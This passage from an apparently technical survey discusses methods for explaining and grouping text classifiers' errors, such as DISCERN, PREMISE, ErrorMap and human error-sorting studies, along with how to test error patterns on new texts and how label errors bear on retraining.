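| Llama-3.1-8B without training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Training nearly doubled the score for new features. The trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B also did better than a model almost nine times its size, which fits the idea that a model has an advantage in explaining itself. But Llama-3.1-8B's predecessor did equally well, and the larger model improved a lot after the researchers aligned its internal activity with the smaller model's. The advantage seems to come from having similar internals rather than from being the same model.

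Li and colleagues report the same kind of advantage when explainers learn to predict whether removing part of an input will change the model's answer. Of their three tasks, this is the closest to explaining an error. For example, a trained explainer could predict whether the film review would still be classified as "positive" without the word "overall". For a single misclassified text, though, deleting the word and running the classifier again is simpler and more reliable.

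## Can explanations of single errors reveal patterns and help repair the classifier?

Deleting a word and rerunning the classifier can show what caused one error. Repairing the classifier requires knowing which other texts it will get wrong for the same reason, and this test can't show that.

Suppose that deleting "decent" corrects the classifier's label for the film review. The classifier may overrate only the word "decent", or mildly positive words in general. It may do so only in the last sentence, or only in reviews so short that one word can change the label. The film review fits all of these patterns. A second misclassified review, "The cast was decent. Would never watch again.", makes the last-sentence pattern unlikely, because "decent" is in the first sentence. A third, with "fine" in place of "decent", suggests that the problem isn't limited to one word.

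*Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) distinguishes systematic errors, which share a cause and often a single fix, from random ones such as novel misspellings, which have no common cause. One misclassified review is not enough to tell whether the error is systematic or random.

A collection of errors can also mislead if nobody compares it with the correct predictions. Seven in ten misclassified reviews might contain a mildly positive word, but this means little if seven in ten correctly classified reviews do too. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) presents PREMISE, a method that searches for word patterns that separate a classifier's errors from its correct predictions, without using a language model. To keep the list short, it favours the set of patterns that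 allows the most compact description of the data. The output is a list of words, so someone still has to work out what they have in common.

A language model can search for patterns instead. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) includes a prompt for this, in a task where the classifiers are also language models. The model receives six classifiers' explanations of the same texts and has to find reasons that repeatedly precede false positives and false negatives. It also has to check whether different classifiers treat the same cue as evidence for opposite labels. But the classifiers' explanations of their own decisions can leave out the real cause, so a pattern in the stated reasons may not be a pattern in the causes.

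### Testing a pattern on new texts

Lungu and Trăușan-Matu suggested that one mildly positive word can make their classifier call a short negative review positive. If they are right, the classifier should misclassify new reviews that fit this description more often than similar reviews that don't. The counts below are invented. All the reviews are negative; "short" means under 20 words and "long" means over 300.

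| New negative reviews | Number | Called "positive" | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with a mildly positive word ("decent", "fine") | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Short, with mild praise in other words ("I didn't mind the ending") | 200 | 24 | 12% |
| Short, no praise | 200 | 16 | 8% |
| Long, with a mildly positive word | 200 | 22 | 11% |
| Long, no praise | 200 | 18 | 9% |

The second row is a control. Reviews with any praise are harder to classify, so comparing only the first and third rows would be a weak test. The gap between 30% and 12% is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 10 to 26, so the words themselves seem to matter. With 20 reviews per row instead of 200, the same rates would mean six errors against two or three, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The long reviews support the rest of the hypothesis, since a mildly positive word raises their error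 rate by only 2 points.

The reviews have to be new because the old ones suggested the hypothesis. A language model can propose dozens of patterns for one set of errors. Out of 100 false patterns tested at the usual 5% significance level, about five will look real.

A higher error rate doesn't prove that the words caused the errors, but the edits used for single errors can help test whether they did. Suppose replacing the mildly positive word with a neutral one corrects 45 of the 60 errors, and replacing some other word in the same reviews corrects 6. Then the pattern explains most of the errors in the group, and at least 15 reviews need another explanation or have more than one cause.

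Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, define two measures of how useful a pattern is. They apply them to language models that answer questions, but the measures also work for classifiers:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct predictions that fit the pattern

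For short reviews with a mildly positive word, the error ratio is 60/140, or 0.43. Measuring coverage requires an ordinary sample of reviews rather than groups of equal size. If the classifier made 500 errors on such a sample and 75 of them fitted the pattern, coverage would be 15%.

Stringham and colleagues consider a pattern worth teaching to users if its error ratio is at least 0.5, meaning that at least one answer in three is wrong. The film review pattern falls just short of this, although it raises the error rate considerably. GPT-3.5 exceeded 0.5 in every mathematics subject of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Users should know that, but the name of a single subject explains little about the errors, because the model did badly in all the mathematics subjects. The error ratio therefore helps us decide where to warn users, but to find a cause we also need the comparison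 with similar texts.

### How DISCERN describes a group of errors

Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DiScErN*, start from groups of texts instead of single explanations. Their method, DISCERN, has five steps:

1. A program sorts the validation texts, which are labelled texts set aside from training, into groups. The texts in a group have the same true label and similar meanings, judged by a model that turns each text into a list of numbers.
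2. The program keeps the groups in which the classifier's error rate is above its overall error rate.
3. GPT-3.5 reads the texts in a group and describes what they have in common.
4. A second language model, Mixtral, checks which texts inside and outside the group fit the description. GPT-3.5 uses the results to revise it. This repeats until the description fits more than 80% of the texts in the group and less than 20% of those outside, for at most five rounds.
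5. GPT-3.5 writes new labelled texts that fit the description, or people label existing texts that fit it. The classifier then trains again with these texts added.

Menon and Srivastava chose a different model for checking to avoid confirmation bias. The loop matters because a first description is often too broad. For a group of negative horror film reviews, for example, "negative film reviews" would fit every text in the group, but also most negative reviews outside it.

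The loop makes the description specific to the group but doesn't connect it to the errors. GPT-3.5 does not receive the predicted labels, so its description can't take into account which texts the classifier got wrong or what labels it gave them. For example, horror reviews might have a high error rate because they often call the special effects "decent". "Negative reviews of horror films" would easily pass the 80% and 20% thresholds, even though the genre doesn't cause the errors. A description that identified the cause better might fail, because "decent" also occurs in reviews of other films.

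The second step also includes groups whose error rates are above average only by chance. If a classifier gets 10% of texts wrong, a group of 20 texts that are no harder than average still has about a one-in-three chance of containing three or more errors, a rate of at least 15%. Rechecking each group's error rate on new texts would remove many of these groups.

### What retraining can show

Menon and Srivastava tested DISCERN mainly on DistilBERT classifiers for three datasets: AG News, TREC (questions sorted into six types) and Covid (tweets sorted by sentiment). They trained each classifier on 1,500 to 4,000 texts, to imitate a project with limited data.

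The table compares DISCERN with two other methods. In the first, GPT-3.5 wrote new texts in the style of examples from the group, without a description. In the second, it used the first description of the group, before any revision. Accuracy is in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Dataset, texts added | Before | No description | First description | Revised description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 500 | 58.5 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 77.2 |
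| TREC, 1,000 | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.0 | 79.2 |
| AG News, 500 | 75.8 | 80.0 | 79.8 | 80.4 |
| AG News, 1,000 | 75.8 | 80.7 | 81.0 | 83.4 |
| Covid, 500 | 47.7 | 51.1 | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Covid, 1,000 | 47.7 | 48.1 | 48.6 | 49.1 |

The revised descriptions did best in every row, but their lead over both alternatives was statistically significant only on AG News with 1,000 added texts. Menon and Srivastava report that error rates in the affected groups fell by at least 10% on the other two datasets.

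Most of the improvement did not depend on the descriptions. On TREC with 1,000 added texts, accuracy rose by 20.7 points with the revised descriptions and by 19.6 points without any. A gain that large suggests the original classifier had seen too few questions of some types, so almost any relevant examples would have helped. On AG News the descriptions contributed more, accounting for about 2.8 of the 7.6 points gained.

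The prompts for the new texts differed only in whether they included the description, so those 2.8 points are fairly good evidence that the descriptions were useful, but much weaker evidence that they were true. In the horror example, GPT-3.5 would write hundreds of negative horror reviews, some probably with faint praise. The classifier would learn from them that a review can include "decent" and still be negative, and its errors would fall even though the description gave the wrong cause.

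A sharper experiment would add the same number of texts based on a deliberately wrong description, such as one from a different group with the same true label. Neither of the two competitors does this. The experiment could also measure improvement separately on new texts that fit the description and new texts that don't. If "decent" is the real problem, training on negative reviews that contain the word should also reduce errors on comedy reviews, while training on horror reviews without it should have little effect.

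The figures also come from the same validation texts that DISCERN used to find the groups. All three ways of writing new texts share this advantage, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects the overall gains. Those gains may be smaller on texts that DISCERN did not use.

Adding texts can also make a classifier worse. On the Covid tweets, accuracy was lower with 1,000 added texts than with 500, whichever method produced them. RoBERTa, a larger classifier, got worse on these tweets after retraining.

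Menon and Srivastava also tested how well the descriptions locate further errors, which is closer to the test on new texts described above. The classifier made more errors on texts that fitted a description than on randomly chosen texts, but it made even more on the texts it was least certain about. Simple uncertainty scores also beat X-MAP's topic profiles in most comparisons. However, a developer can read a description and decide what data to collect, which these scores don't allow.

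Descriptions were also easier for people to use than examples. In a study with 24 workers, people correctly identified new members of a problem group 79.2% of the time with a description and 62.5% with example texts. The task measures whether people can tell which texts belong to the group, and they could do that equally well with a description such as "negative reviews of horror films" whether or not the genre causes the errors.

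### Explaining errors one by one, then grouping them

Later methods work in the opposite order. A language model explains each error separately, and then it or another model sorts the explanations into types. The two methods described here analyse answers that language models wrote, such as translations or solutions to mathematics problems, rather than the predictions of text classifiers.

*LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (Chirkova, Ajayi and colleagues, 2025) gives a language model the task, the correct answer and the faulty answer, and has it name the most important problem. The model then goes through the explanations one by one, adding each to an existing error type or creating a new one. The final report lists the error types with a count for each.

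The researchers compared GPT-4o's explanations with their own for 297 faulty answers from 12 datasets. Another language model classified the two explanations as matching in 66% of cases. The rate ranged from 94% for turning pizza orders into a formal notation to 19% for questions from a lifestyle forum.

Some of the mismatches would matter for classifiers too. In one case, a program accepted an answer only if it contained the correct answer word for word, and it rejected an answer that gave a name in English instead of Russian. GPT-4o attributed the error to extra information in the answer, but extra words can't prevent a match. In another case, an answer was cut off at the system's length limit. GPT-4o wrote that the answer was incomplete, which is true but doesn't identify the cause. If the report lists the error under "incomplete answers", the developer may rewrite the prompt when the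 fix is to raise the limit.

The grouping was much less reliable than the explanations. Chirkova and colleagues measured agreement with the human groups using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for random ones. GPT-4o scored 0.14 on the real errors and 0.73 on artificial data, which the researchers made by having GPT-4o reword each problem in a known list many times. The scores differ partly because the real explanations were often already wrong before they were grouped. People can also reasonably group the same errors in different ways, so a low score doesn't always mean a bad report. But the counts in such a report aren't very trustworthy until somebody has checked a sample.

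*ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) does this on a larger scale. In its method, ErrorMap, a language model compares a wrong answer with the reference answer and, where possible, with correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct solution requires, finds the first major error and gives it a short label. Language models then merge the labels into categories over several rounds. This produced 17 categories, including "Computation Error" and "Missing Required Element", from about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets.

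A language model checked the categories by choosing whether an error better fit its assigned category or a random alternative. It picked the assigned category 92% of the time. The test is lenient, because guessing would give 50% and a random alternative is often easy to reject. It also doesn't establish what caused the error, since nobody changed anything and reran the original model.

ErrorMap works best when a wrong answer includes visible reasoning, because the mistake then appears in the text. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues note that many classification tasks lack such reasoning, and they chose datasets with interpretable outputs. A BERT classifier that mislabels the film review returns only "positive" and a probability. If a language model explained hundreds of such errors from the texts and labels, its explanations would be guesses, and sorting them would show which guesses it makes most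 often.

One remedy would be for the language model to group test results instead of guesses. For each misclassified text, a program could record which neutral replacements corrected the prediction and how much each one changed the margin. If "decent", "fine" and "watchable" kept appearing among the replaced words, the language model could propose that mildly positive words cause the errors, and somebody could test this on new reviews. None of the studies discussed here tried this with a text classifier.

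### How people sort a classifier's errors

de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, did study text classifiers, with people in place of the language model. They collected reviews that BERT and four simpler classifiers built on BERT's representations had all got wrong, and took 60 from each of three datasets: one of Amazon product reviews and two of film reviews. Eight evaluators, half from computer science and half from linguistics, saw each review with its dataset label and predicted label. They decided whether the model or the label was wrong, and why. Four people judged each review.

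The types of error depended on what was being reviewed. In the Amazon reviews, the most common reason was ambivalence, where praise and criticism balance. It accounted for 30% of the errors in the paper's results, although the introduction gives 40%. Sarcasm was almost absent there but was a leading reason for errors in the film reviews. A pattern found on one dataset may therefore not hold on another, even for the same task.

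In 52 reviews, the evaluators thought the model had missed clear signs of the right label. They sorted these errors into finer linguistic types. More than half of those in the Amazon reviews involved comparisons or contrasts. In one of the film datasets, a third required knowledge of people or events. One such review calls the director Jean-Luc Godard the "granddad" of a film movement.

The evaluators agreed on the reason in 81% of cases, but two votes out of four could count as a consensus if the other two evaluators disagreed. More importantly, their agreement does not show that they found the classifier's reason. They had no attribution scores and could not run the classifier, so their categories describe what makes a review difficult for a person to interpret. The study also did not compare the errors with correctly classified reviews. If sarcasm were equally common in those, it would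 not explain the errors. As with DISCERN's descriptions, researchers could test this explanation by measuring the error rate on new sarcastic reviews and on similar sincere ones.

The clearest practical finding is that some apparent mistakes come from wrong labels in the dataset. The evaluators blamed the label for 33% of the apparent mistakes on Amazon, and for 17% and 7% in the two film datasets. One review that says a rope "completely broke off after a couple of months" was labeled "positive". Some of the apparent mistakes of Lungu and Trăușan-Matu's classifier were also suspected label errors in IMDB. Label errors are a particular danger when repairing a classifier by retraining. If a language model writes more texts like the rope review, with the same label, they would teach the classifier to treat complaints about broken ropes as positive. The labels therefore have to be checked before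 the errors are grouped.

### Whether patterns help people anticipate errors

A pattern in a model's errors can be useful even without retraining, because it can warn people when not to rely on the model. Stringham and colleagues investigated why an earlier attempt to teach people such patterns had failed to improve their answers. They first checked whether language models can find patterns known to exist. For two sets of exam questions, they used the existing subject labels to identify topics on which a model often failed. They then used several methods to describe the failures, and another language model scored how well the descriptions matched the known topics, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect).

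The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the failed questions at once and asked it to describe what they had in common. It scored between 2.9 and 4.5, depending on the questions and the model under study. A method that grouped similar questions and revised its descriptions with counterexamples, much as DISCERN does, scored between 2.4 and 3.1.

A method that compared the failures with the correct answers usually did worse than the simple one. This is only weak evidence against such comparisons, because the score counts the known patterns that a method finds and does not penalise false ones. A method can therefore do well by listing every topic that appears among the failures. GPT-4o got its highest score, 4.5, on the mathematics questions from MMLU, where all five subjects counted as failure patterns.

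In the last part of the study, 20 people judged whether they would use a language model for each of 20 questions, then learned descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses and judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them got better at anticipating its failures, though practice may account for part of the improvement, since no group repeated the questions without the lesson. The earlier study instead measured how often people and the model together got the right answer, and people who know a model is unreliable may still be unable to answer the question themselves.

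The lesson also made people worse in some subjects. Their accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% for questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios. In the subjects where it fell, people seem to have applied descriptions that didn't clearly fit the question. A warning about "mildly positive words" in film reviews could cause the same problem, because one reader might count "good" as mildly positive and another only "passable". Examples that barely fit the pattern and examples that barely miss it would make the warning easier to apply, and the error rates on new reviews would show which words it should cover.
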